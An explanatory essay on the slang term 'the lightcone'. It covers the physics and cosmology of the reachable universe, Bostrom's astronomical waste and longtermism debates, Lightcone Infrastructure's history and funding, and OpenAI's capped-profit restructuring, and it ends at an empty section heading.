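# "The lightcone": a physics term used as slang for the whole reachable future

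## What is a light cone, and how much of the universe could we reach?

"The lightcone" is slang for everything in the future universe that could be reached from Earth, treated as one thing that people could win, lose or share. Rationalists (the community around the discussion site LessWrong), effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) and people in AI use the term, usually to describe what is at stake in how AI turns out. For instance, the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure tells its donors about a human future "spanning billions of flourishing galaxies, reaching far into our future light cone".

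The term comes from relativity, where every event has a light cone. An event is a single place at a single moment, such as the flash of a bulb. Its future light cone is all the points in space and time that something moving at or below the speed of light could reach from it. Its past light cone is all the points from which such a thing could have reached it. Since no influence travels faster than light, an event can affect only what is in its future light cone and be affected only by what is in its past light cone.

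A light cone is easiest to see on a graph with time on the vertical axis and location on the horizontal axis, showing only one of the three dimensions of space. If distance is in light years and time in years, a ray of light climbs at 45 degrees, an object at rest traces a vertical line, and a spacecraft traces a path in between. Two rays leaving an event in opposite directions make a V, and adding a second dimension of space turns the V into a cone. As PBS's *Future lightcone* explains, anything travelling at light speed or slower can reach the points inside the cone, only light can reach the points on its surface, and the event has no effect on the points outside. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so what someone does today could affect what happens there five years from now, but not three.

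This geometry goes back to the mathematician Hermann Minkowski, who in 1908 recast Einstein's special relativity as the geometry of four-dimensional spacetime. He called the cone's two halves *Vorkegel* and *Nachkegel*, roughly "fore-cone" and "after-cone", and the name "light cone" came later.

### Why the cone has a finite reach

In Minkowski's spacetime the cone widens for ever, so a patient enough traveller could reach any place. Our universe is different because it expands. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) worked out how the expansion affects the cone.

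Distant galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches. Cosmologists track this stretching with the scale factor, a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. The comoving distance is the ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. The two distances are equal today, and the comoving distance between two far-apart galaxies barely changes as space expands. Ord's distances are comoving.

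Light slows down when measured this way. Once space has doubled in size, a ray crosses only half a comoving light year in a year. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, a constant "dark energy" (the Λ) makes the expansion accelerate, and in the long run distances will double every 12 billion years. Suppose for simplicity that they already do. A ray leaving Earth now would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, halving each time. The total distance, 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … billion comoving light years, would never exceed 17.3 billion.

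In general, the reach is c∫dt/a(t), integrated from now to the infinite future, and it is finite whenever a(t) grows fast enough for the integral to converge. Cosmologists call the boundary at this distance the event horizon. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) defines it by the same integral and notes that it exists only in an accelerating universe. Ord puts its present radius at 16.5 billion light years, slightly below the simplified figure because the expansion rate has not yet fallen to its eventual steady value. The region inside had no official name, so Ord proposed "the affectable universe" for the part of space that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach.

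The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, much larger than the 16.5 billion of the region we could reach. Light that set out at the Big Bang and travelled for ever could get at most 62.9 billion light years, the sum of the two radii. A ray that set out then and is passing Earth today has covered 46.4 billion light years of that distance and has 16.5 billion left. Each year, the observable radius grows by about one light year and the reachable radius shrinks by the same amount.

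Volume goes with the cube of the radius, and (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ is about 0.045. At these scales galaxies lie fairly evenly through space, so we can affect about 4.5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. For the absolute number Ord uses a published estimate of galaxy density and gets 17.5 billion affectable galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. The shell that drops out of reach each year is one light year thick and contains about three galaxies. That is a minute share of the total. A delay of a million years before setting out would lose some 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a moral argument on losses of this kind.)

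We can see many galaxies that we could never reach, though people often assume that anything visible could in principle be visited. Any galaxy with a redshift above 1.8 is already out of reach, and that includes a great many of those in the deepest photographs. We could in principle reach some galaxies that recede faster than light, which is also contrary to a common belief. Recession reaches light speed at 14.4 billion light years, well inside the affectable universe. A light ray sent from Earth can catch up with some galaxies beyond that distance because the expansion of the space the ray has already crossed carries it outwards too.

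### Travel below the speed of light

A spacecraft travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light could. At half light speed, the radius falls to about 8.25 billion light years and the volume to an eighth, leaving about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, the volume falls to a thousandth, or about 20 million galaxies. Speed therefore matters far more than an early start. By Ord's figures, a delay of 50 million years reduces the reachable volume by about 1%, whereas halving the speed reduces it by 87.5%.

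Keeping a constant speed is hard because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. The craft needs either continuous thrust or stops where it can build up speed again. Coasting all the way could cut the distance it could travel by as much as half, although it would need less braking on arrival. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a craft starting from Earth could not escape the Milky Way.

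Expansion also does not pull apart systems that gravity binds tightly enough. The Milky Way and 54 other galaxies form such a system, the Local Group, and they will stay together while everything else recedes. In 150 billion years, space will have stretched about 2,750-fold, and light will be able to reach only 6.3 million light years in comoving distance, which is measured on today's scale. A neighbouring group that is that far away today will then be about 17 billion light years away, and no signal sent from here at that point will ever reach it. The date is approximate (earlier calculations gave 100 and 175 billion years), but on the standard model the outcome is the same, and our descendants would have only the contents of the Local Group. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time.

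### Where the slang and the physics part

Every event has its own light cone. The slang can still say "the" light cone because the differences among people now on Earth are tiny. Light would cross the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, so the cones of two people on opposite sides of the planet differ by at most about 0.04 light seconds, compared with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Over an eighty-year life the radius shrinks by eighty light years, or one part in 200 million.

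The slang's use of "reach" is more of a problem. The light cone marks the limit of any influence, however faint. Television broadcasts are already on their way to the edge of the affectable universe, where they will be so faint and redshifted that they may be undetectable. People who talk about winning or sharing the lightcone mean settling the galaxies and using what is in them. Ord calls the part that spacecraft could get to and settle "the settleable universe". Its size depends on the spacecraft's top speed, which nobody knows. If that speed were a tenth of light speed, the slang would overstate how much we could settle by a factor of a thousand. Even within the settleable part, dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up about 98% of all matter, and it may be impossible to use either. Some of it may also already be inhabited.

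People who spread across the reachable region could not all stay in contact. The farthest anyone could travel from Earth and still return, or send back a report, is about 8.2 billion light years, half the region's radius. Around 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. Settlers who went beyond it could never get word to Earth, and after the era of isolation begins, no group of galaxies could get word to any other.

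### If dark energy is weakening

Ord's figures all assume ΛCDM, in which the density of dark energy stays constant forever. Dark energy of this kind, called a cosmological constant, has w = −1, where w is the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is instead a constant between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the region we could reach is still finite. If w is above −1/3, there is no such limit. If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

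How much of the universe we could reach depends on how it expands in the far future, so evidence of acceleration today does not settle the question. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul argued that expansion was not speeding up, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm. A better-supported challenge comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. Its March 2025 results suggested that expansion is still accelerating but that dark energy is weakening.

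The inference depends on combining several kinds of measurement. DESI uses a regular pattern in the spacing of galaxies as a ruler. Supernovae (exploding stars) give nearer distances, and the afterglow of the Big Bang (the cosmic microwave background) fixes conditions in the early universe. According to Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, ΛCDM fits each of these well, but with a different density of matter each time. Letting dark energy vary makes them agree better. The combined data initially differed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 standard deviations (4.2σ), but better-calibrated supernova data have since reduced this to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. Physicists normally want 5σ before they claim a discovery. Lahav and Shah translate 3.2σ into odds of about five to one and conclude that the case is "Not Proven", a verdict from Scottish law.

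Other analyses from 2026 reach similar results. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues, 2026) found that DESI data alone were within 1σ of a cosmological constant. The gap rose to 2.8σ when microwave background data were added, and to 3.1σ when supernovae were included as well. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 2.2σ using data from a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, and 3.0σ when those data are combined with DESI and the microwave background, which it calls a "weak preference" for evolving dark energy.

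Doubts about the signal usually focus on the supernova data. Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?*, found that the signal disappeared when they left out the nearest supernovae. But Abbott and colleagues left out supernovae altogether and still got 2.6σ, so a fault in those data probably cannot explain the whole signal. Cosmologists remain divided. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" by the result, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that DESI's interpretation is wrong.

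If dark energy does fade away, light from Earth would eventually reach every galaxy. In the evolving model that Lahav and Shah plot, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years. The scale factor then grows roughly as t^(2/3), and the integral for light's reach grows without limit as t^(1/3). Going twice as far would take about eight times as long, but the Local Group would never be cut off from other galaxies. Ord doubts that this would mean infinite resources, because most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived to use it, and in a large enough universe an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others.

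Even if dark energy is weakening, however, there may still be a limit to how far we could reach. The usual formula, w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), is a convenient fit to the past. With the values Lahav and Shah use for illustration, w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85, w passes −1/3 once space has stretched by another half. It then keeps rising for ever, a feature of such fits that *ΛCDM* (2025) calls surprising. No observation tests the formula's future values. Dark energy might weaken for a while and then level off, in which case our reach would stay finite, though larger than 16.5 billion light years.

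Models that include more physics disagree about the universe's fate. In *Relaxation Dark Energy*, Tasinato (2026) proposes a model in which dark energy eventually thins out at the same rate as matter and acceleration stops, though Tasinato says this prediction depends on the model's assumed law. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted a model in which the universe may eventually collapse, which would limit the time available for travel. Lahav and Shah say the data do not favour a collapse. They expect that three years of supernovae from the new Rubin Observatory, added to the existing surveys, will probably be enough to reach 5σ if the present best estimates hold.

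## Why would the reachable universe matter so much morally?

The best-known argument that the size of the reachable universe matters morally comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Almost all of the energy from stars goes unused, although an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost as a result, and Bostrom estimated how many lives it amounts to.

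The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own. Bostrom assumes it contains about 10^13 stars. A computer built around a star and powered by its light might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If a computer can run a mind by reproducing what a brain does, one star could run 10^25 minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second.

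Bostrom also gives a version without computers. With 10^10 biological people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean about 10^14 fewer lives.

Both versions leave out nearly all of the lightcone. Bostrom later estimated that about ten million times as many stars are within reach. The paper uses a small region because that is enough to make the point, and because another civilisation is more likely to have settled parts of a larger one first.

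### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom concludes from these figures that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Delay would lose only a small part of the future's potential value, while an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or anything else that permanently destroys most of that value) would lose nearly all of it.

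Delaying the use of resources by 1% of the time they stay usable loses 1% of their expected value. Raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point gains at least that much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even if the resources stay usable for only one billion, the percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's paper gives the figure as "over 10 million years".

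Cosmology gives a second way to check this. Waiting also lets galaxies slip out of reach, but each year of delay shrinks the reachable volume by only about one part in five billion. Ord points out that a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it improved our chance of success, the speed of our spacecraft or the quality of what we did in each galaxy by one part in five billion. Losing 1% of the volume takes 50 million years, so Bostrom's figure is cautious. If our chance of success is only 50%, adding one percentage point increases it by a fiftieth of its value, which would justify a delay of about 100 million years.

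The comparison assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, ten years of delay adds about one percentage point of risk, which could cancel what the delay was meant to gain. In practice, this added risk matters much more than the galaxies lost by waiting.

### How large is the cosmic endowment?

"Cosmic endowment" is Bostrom's term for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use. His estimate of it comes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a LessWrong post in March 2026 brought it to new readers.

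Self-replicating probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light, and about 2 × 10^20 at 99% of it. Suppose a tenth of those stars have a planet that people could live on, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, the stars within reach of the faster probes could support about 10^35 lives.

The total is far larger if it includes digital minds. Solar collectors surrounding a star could power about 10^47 operations per second, and a typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds. Across 10^20 stars, that allows 10^85 operations. Running a human mind for a hundred years would take about 10^27 operations, so this would be enough for 10^58 such lives. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, gives the same totals and calls the number of operations a minimum.

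Other estimates differ widely. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* counts 4 × 10^20 stars but allows only 10^42 operations per second for each, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's 2014 figure. Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at between 10^21 and 10^23. Bostrom's totals are also capacities rather than forecasts. Newberry writes in *How many lives does the future hold* that nobody had previously seriously tried to estimate how many future lives we should expect.

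### What if other civilisations are expanding too?

Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives assumes that the reachable universe contains no alien civilizations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that it probably contains some, because humanity appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history.

Hanson and colleagues assume that life must pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each unlikely to happen within a planet's lifetime. With n such steps, the chance of having passed them all by time t grows as t^n. Advanced life is therefore much more likely to appear on long-lived planets, and over 99% of it should appear later than today, unless n is below 3 and habitable planets last less than 50 billion years. To explain why we arrived so early, they propose that "grabby" civilisations spread quickly, visibly change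 the space they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. A civilisation like ours must therefore arise before grabby ones take over its region of space.

In their model, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We do not see them because they expand at close to light speed, so they reach most places soon after their light does. Each ends up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. If we ended up with the same share, it would be 700 to 200,000 times smaller than Ord's 20 billion affectable galaxies, and Bostrom's 10^58 lives would fall to between 10^53 and 10^55. But the 2003 argument would still hold, because even 10^5 galaxies would fill far more space than the Virgo Supercluster.

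We would lose more by delaying if we had neighbouring civilisations. Suppose they expand as fast as we would, and we would meet them in 200 million years if we set out now. Each year of delay would then reduce the volume we eventually occupy by about one part in 130 million, some 40 times Ord's figure. An extra percentage point of safety would still be worth a delay of more than a million years.

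Our extinction would also be a smaller loss if we had neighbours, since they could use the resources we left. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that they would take 84%. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* hypothesises that they would create about as much value with those resources as we would. If both are right, our extinction would lose only 16% of the value at stake, and making sure that any civilisation we create has good values would matter more. But the hypothesis about equal value rests mainly on a presumption that we are typical, and a sixfold reduction in the loss is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

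The evidence for grabby aliens is indirect. Hanson and colleagues treat the date humanity appeared as a typical sample and infer the speed of expansion from an empty-looking sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without visibly changing galaxies. If so, our failure to see a frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

### Does value grow in proportion to resources?

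Even a huge endowment is overwhelmingly important only if several other things are true. First, twice the resources would have to produce about twice the value.

Most goods have diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects cosmic resources to far exceed what we could use for the welfare of everyone now alive. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of stars, going from one star to 10^20 would be worth only twenty times as much as going from one star to ten. Risking what we already have for a chance at the rest would then make little sense.

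The usual reply is that extra resources have diminishing returns within a life but not across lives. Someone who already has a galaxy gains little from a second one, but new people living there could have lives as good as anyone else's. The same commenter suggests using the surplus to create new minds. This reply works only if creating happy people adds value.

Even if value does keep growing with resources, it has a limit. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out that the matter a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. Exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, which is barely long enough to settle the Milky Way. They calculate that even if all the mass in the Milky Way's neighbourhood were turned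 into people, each producing $1 million a year, the average return over that period would be only about 0.08% a year.

Sandberg and Manheim conclude that our decisions cannot create infinite value. This helps anyone comparing expected values, since infinite ones are hard to compare. The stakes can still be large, because 10^58 lives is finite. Their conclusion depends on current physics, and they accept that they cannot completely rule out the alternatives.

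### Do possible people count?

Many people think we have reason to make people's lives happier but no reason to create extra people just because they would be happy. On this view, often called neutrality, it is no loss if 10^58 people never exist, and a larger number would not change that. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises the usual calculations on other grounds but remarks that neutrality "may carry the day against even astronomical numbers".

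A common reply uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Neutrality also has trouble with miserable lives. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to create a child who will only suffer, so possible people seem to count at least when their lives would be bad. But neither point shows that value increases with every happy life. Someone could think extinction terrible because it would end all art, science and culture, and that loss would not be 10^20 times worse if there were 10^20 stars to settle.

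Much depends on this premise. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people who already exist. In the simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without the AI and 1,400 with it, because it could cure ageing. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching at once raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. When waiting can make the AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, in contrast, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

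*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sets the astronomical stakes aside. It leaves out digital minds and aliens, and cites *Astronomical Waste* for the finding that very long delays can be best when future generations count. Introducing the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that a planned analysis from that perspective "might never get done". He told a critic there that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it could be one part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

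### Do digital minds count?

The figure of 10^58 lives is higher than 10^35 only because it includes digital minds. If a computer that reproduces a brain's operations feels nothing, a universe full of such computers might contain no wellbeing. Nobody has a test that could settle whether such a computer feels anything. Many philosophers think the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on, while others think biology is essential.

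Even if digital minds don't count morally, Bostrom's biological version still implies an enormous loss of 10^14 lives per second. And a person who thinks there is a 10% chance that digital minds count should still expect about 10^57 lives' worth of value from the full endowment. This second argument relies heavily on small probabilities, and it could equally justify pursuing much less plausible sources of value.

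It is also unclear what would count as a "life" for a mind that could be copied, merged or kept running indefinitely. Pablo (2022) says in a summary of Bostrom's figures that humans are the unit only for convenience.

### Can we predictably affect the far future?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. It requires that we can do so predictably, which there are good reasons to doubt. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that experts often forecast politics and economics little better than chance, and that there are few historical examples of people successfully predicting events even centuries ahead.

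Tarsney compares giving $1 million to people in extreme poverty with spending it on research into pandemics that might end civilisation. In the model, the research slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. But later events could erase the difference. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually take its place. If such events have a constant yearly probability r, the difference lasts at least t years with a probability of about e^(−rt).

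In one version of the model, humanity settles space and the resources it controls grow roughly as t³. In simplified form, the expected benefit is then proportional to ∫t³e^(−rt)dt = 6/r⁴, so a tenfold increase in r divides it by 10,000. In the other version, humanity stays on Earth and the benefit is proportional to 1/r.

Nobody knows r, however, and its smallest possible values contribute most of the expected benefit. Reducing r from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies 6/r⁴ by 10^12. Even if the lower value had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, it would contribute a thousand times more to the expected benefit than the higher one. Tarsney (2023) therefore concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and accepts tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily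 on those probabilities. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, including about the speed of interstellar travel.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction reduces the value of preventing it. In the paper's simplest model, every century has value v and the same extinction risk r, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. Some people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk near 20%. If the risk stays that high, the future is worth four centuries like ours, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth one. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 4.5 present centuries. If value grows with the cube of time, as in space settlement, the same method would give about 60 present centuries.

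Cutting the risk is worth much more if the risk is high now but will soon fall for good. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period a "time of perils". If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, the same cut is worth 160 present centuries even without growth, but it is worth only a tenth of a present century if the danger lasts fifty centuries. Thorstad finds little evidence that greater wisdom or wealth will end the danger quickly, but he leaves aside whether AI might. Ord notes that independent settlements would make a civilisation much harder to destroy, so space settlement might also help.

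Thorstad also objects to calling a risk reduction tiny when it would require enormous changes. Bostrom has argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, even if humanity never left Earth. He is counting that cut as a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years. To have even that chance at a constant level of risk, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% estimate.

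Background dangers also matter, because people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. In one model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that this rises to between $50 and $200 if the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, which is comparable to about $100 for the best global health programmes.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, replies that these corrections remove only a few orders of magnitude from a far larger number. It also argues that we should assign some real probability to humanity eventually reaching near-zero risk, and that even a low probability of this keeps the expected value of reducing existential risk extremely large. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks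 it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that risk will stay at 20% forever. If the chance of lasting safety is, say, 5%, the argument doesn't depend on one-in-a-billion probabilities about how long humanity will last. It still depends on how much a particular project reduces the risk, which can't be estimated from the size of the lightcone.

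## Who says "the lightcone", and what do they mean by it?

It is unclear who first used the physics term as slang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it that way in a May 2019 interview with the technology newsletter StrictlyVC, but the slang is probably much older.

People use "the lightcone" to mean different things. Some use it to convey how much depends on the coming decades, which requires only that the future could be very large. Others mean something that a single company, government or AI could seize, which also requires that one of them could get too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. Still others talk about sharing the lightcone out, which makes sense only if the shares would still mean something millions of years from now.

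Some uses of the name are unrelated to the slang. The biologist Michael Levin talks about a "cognitive light cone", which organism.earth's *Cognitive Light Cone* defines as the range of things that can matter to a mind at a given moment. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, has a podcast called Lightcone.

### The lightcone as what is at stake

Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal to donors, which mentions billions of flourishing galaxies, is typical of how people use the word to describe the stakes. It then warns that humanity might not survive the century. A footnote adds that the future could be even bigger than the light cone, "depending on how the acausal trade stuff works out". Acausal trade is hypothetical cooperation between parties who can never communicate, in which each predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly. If it is possible, we might be able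 to influence what happens in places that no signal from Earth could reach.

The word also appears in lighter posts. In *primbin's Shortform* in November 2026, primbin (2026) asked where people should go if AI turns out well and humanity "sets off to colonize the lightcone". primbin suggested the core of the Shapley Supercluster, describing it as about 5,000 times the mass of our Local Group and the heaviest known structure that gravity will hold together. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Once expansion has isolated the groups of galaxies, the inhabitants of a heavier one will have more matter and energy to use, but each person's share will also depend on how many others go there.

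primbin added that it would be a compelling site for a second Lighthaven campus. The first is in Berkeley, California, and belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure.

### How Lightcone Infrastructure got its name

Oliver Habryka founded a team in 2017 to revive the LessWrong website. By 2021 it had taken on other projects, and "the LessWrong team" could mean either the whole organisation or the part that ran the site. Habryka asked colleagues, friends and the language model GPT-3 for name suggestions and chose Lightcone Infrastructure. Pablo, in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, dates the announcement to 30 September 2021.

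Habryka liked the light cone as a symbol because it represented the scale of humanity's opportunity. He said that if things went right, people could fill almost all of it with flourishing life, across billions of galaxies and for some 10^36 years. The astronomical waste argument rests on the same idea but emphasizes what could be lost.

One reader had instead assumed that the name "lightcone" meant a siloed organisation, in which one branch cannot affect the others. That is a reasonable guess for someone who knows the physics, since a light cone also marks the limits of what an event can influence.

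Another reader took the stated stakes at face value and objected to Lightcone's policy of paying staff 30% less than they could earn in industry. The reader thought this was a mistake for an organisation with billions of galaxies to win, especially when effective altruism seemed to have plenty of money. Defenders of the policy replied that lower pay attracts people who care about the mission. Others worried about good candidates who wanted to buy a house or raise children. The size of the lightcone doesn't settle this dispute, because it raises the value of anything helpful the same money could buy, as well as the value of a better engineer.

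High stakes also make it worse to be wrong about whether you are helping. In August 2021 Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related causes, at a rent of $70,000 a month. It closed the office in March 2023, a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism. Habryka wrote at the time that he had great doubts about whether what he had helped build was good for the world, partly because he thought the community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

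### What Lightcone Infrastructure does now

The organisation runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a site for technical research) and Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that hosts conferences and residencies. It also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by a separate group, the AI Futures team. Lightcone Infrastructure counted more than 9 million views of the scenario in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* lists other websites Lightcone designed, including one for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI and one for a report on how the Democratic Party could win elections.

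Lightcone's funding has become less secure. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) lists grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work that Open Philanthropy would no longer support. In a fundraising post, Lightcone said that many of its former institutional funders had since stopped giving or cut back because of political or institutional constraints, and that they still thought its work cost-effective. Lightcone now depends mainly on private donors.

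Lighthaven comes close to paying for itself. In 2025 it cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million from clients. Donations covered the $400,000 gap, $1.7 million for LessWrong and the other projects, and $1 million in interest still owed from 2024. For 2026 Lightcone needed about $2 million and hoped to raise $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, it expected to shut down and sell Lighthaven. The counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* has shown $1,457,155, just above that minimum.

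### The lightcone as something to capture

OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman said in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

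This uses the physics term loosely and makes a strong economic claim. One company could capture nearly all future value only if its AI stayed so far ahead that no competitor could win a share, and if no government were both able and willing to take the gains away.

The remark became widely known through an open letter of April 2025, *Not for Private Gain*. It probably dates from 2019, since a footnote in the letter cites a video of the interview from 18 May 2019. That date also fits the subject, because two months earlier OpenAI had announced a new structure that limited what investors could earn. The letter's text dates the remark to 2020, and Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* repeats that date.

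OpenAI began as a nonprofit and decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it could raise in donations. To raise money from investors without promising them the whole future, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped their returns. OpenAI (2019) said that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that later investors would probably have lower caps. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion, which is enormous by ordinary standards but would be negligible compared with the company's gains if it ended up with the lightcone.

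In practice, this safeguard for a world with AGI could start to matter much sooner, while OpenAI was still just a very successful company. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its valuation of $300 billion in 2025 would already have brought the first investors to their limit. This ignores dilution, which shrinks early stakes when a company issues new shares.

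By then OpenAI wanted to change its structure again. Under the plan, its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares. OpenAI said investors wanted a simpler structure and its competitors could offer ordinary equity. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had raised over $46 billion since the previous October and had reportedly agreed that investors could ask for most of it back if the change did not go through in time.

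*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Whitmer and colleagues, 2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. More than 30 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several former OpenAI employees. Its section on what OpenAI means by AGI opens with Altman's remark and the company's own talk of "close to infinite wealth". If AGI is worth that much, removing the cap could move a vast amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders.

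The signatories cared even more about control. Under the existing structure, AGI would belong to the nonprofit, which had a legal duty to humanity that the attorneys general could enforce. The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for losing this, because money could no longer buy the nonprofit the same influence over how the technology develops. Their argument applies equally if AGI never gives anyone access to other galaxies and is only the most important technology of the century.

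In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that it would remove the cap. The company said, as quoted in a discussion of *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but that with many strong AGI companies it preferred ordinary shares for everyone. In other words, OpenAI no longer expected any one company to capture the lightcone. One commenter there read the statement as an admission that AI would not be a winner-take-all market. Another replied that OpenAI would say so whatever it believed, because saying so gave the company a respectable reason to remove the cap and made fundraising easier.

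OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. The letter's signatories had wanted to keep both nonprofit control and the cap on profits, but they got only nonprofit control. If OpenAI ever came to own a large part of the future, its investors' share would have no upper limit.

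### The lightcone as something to divide

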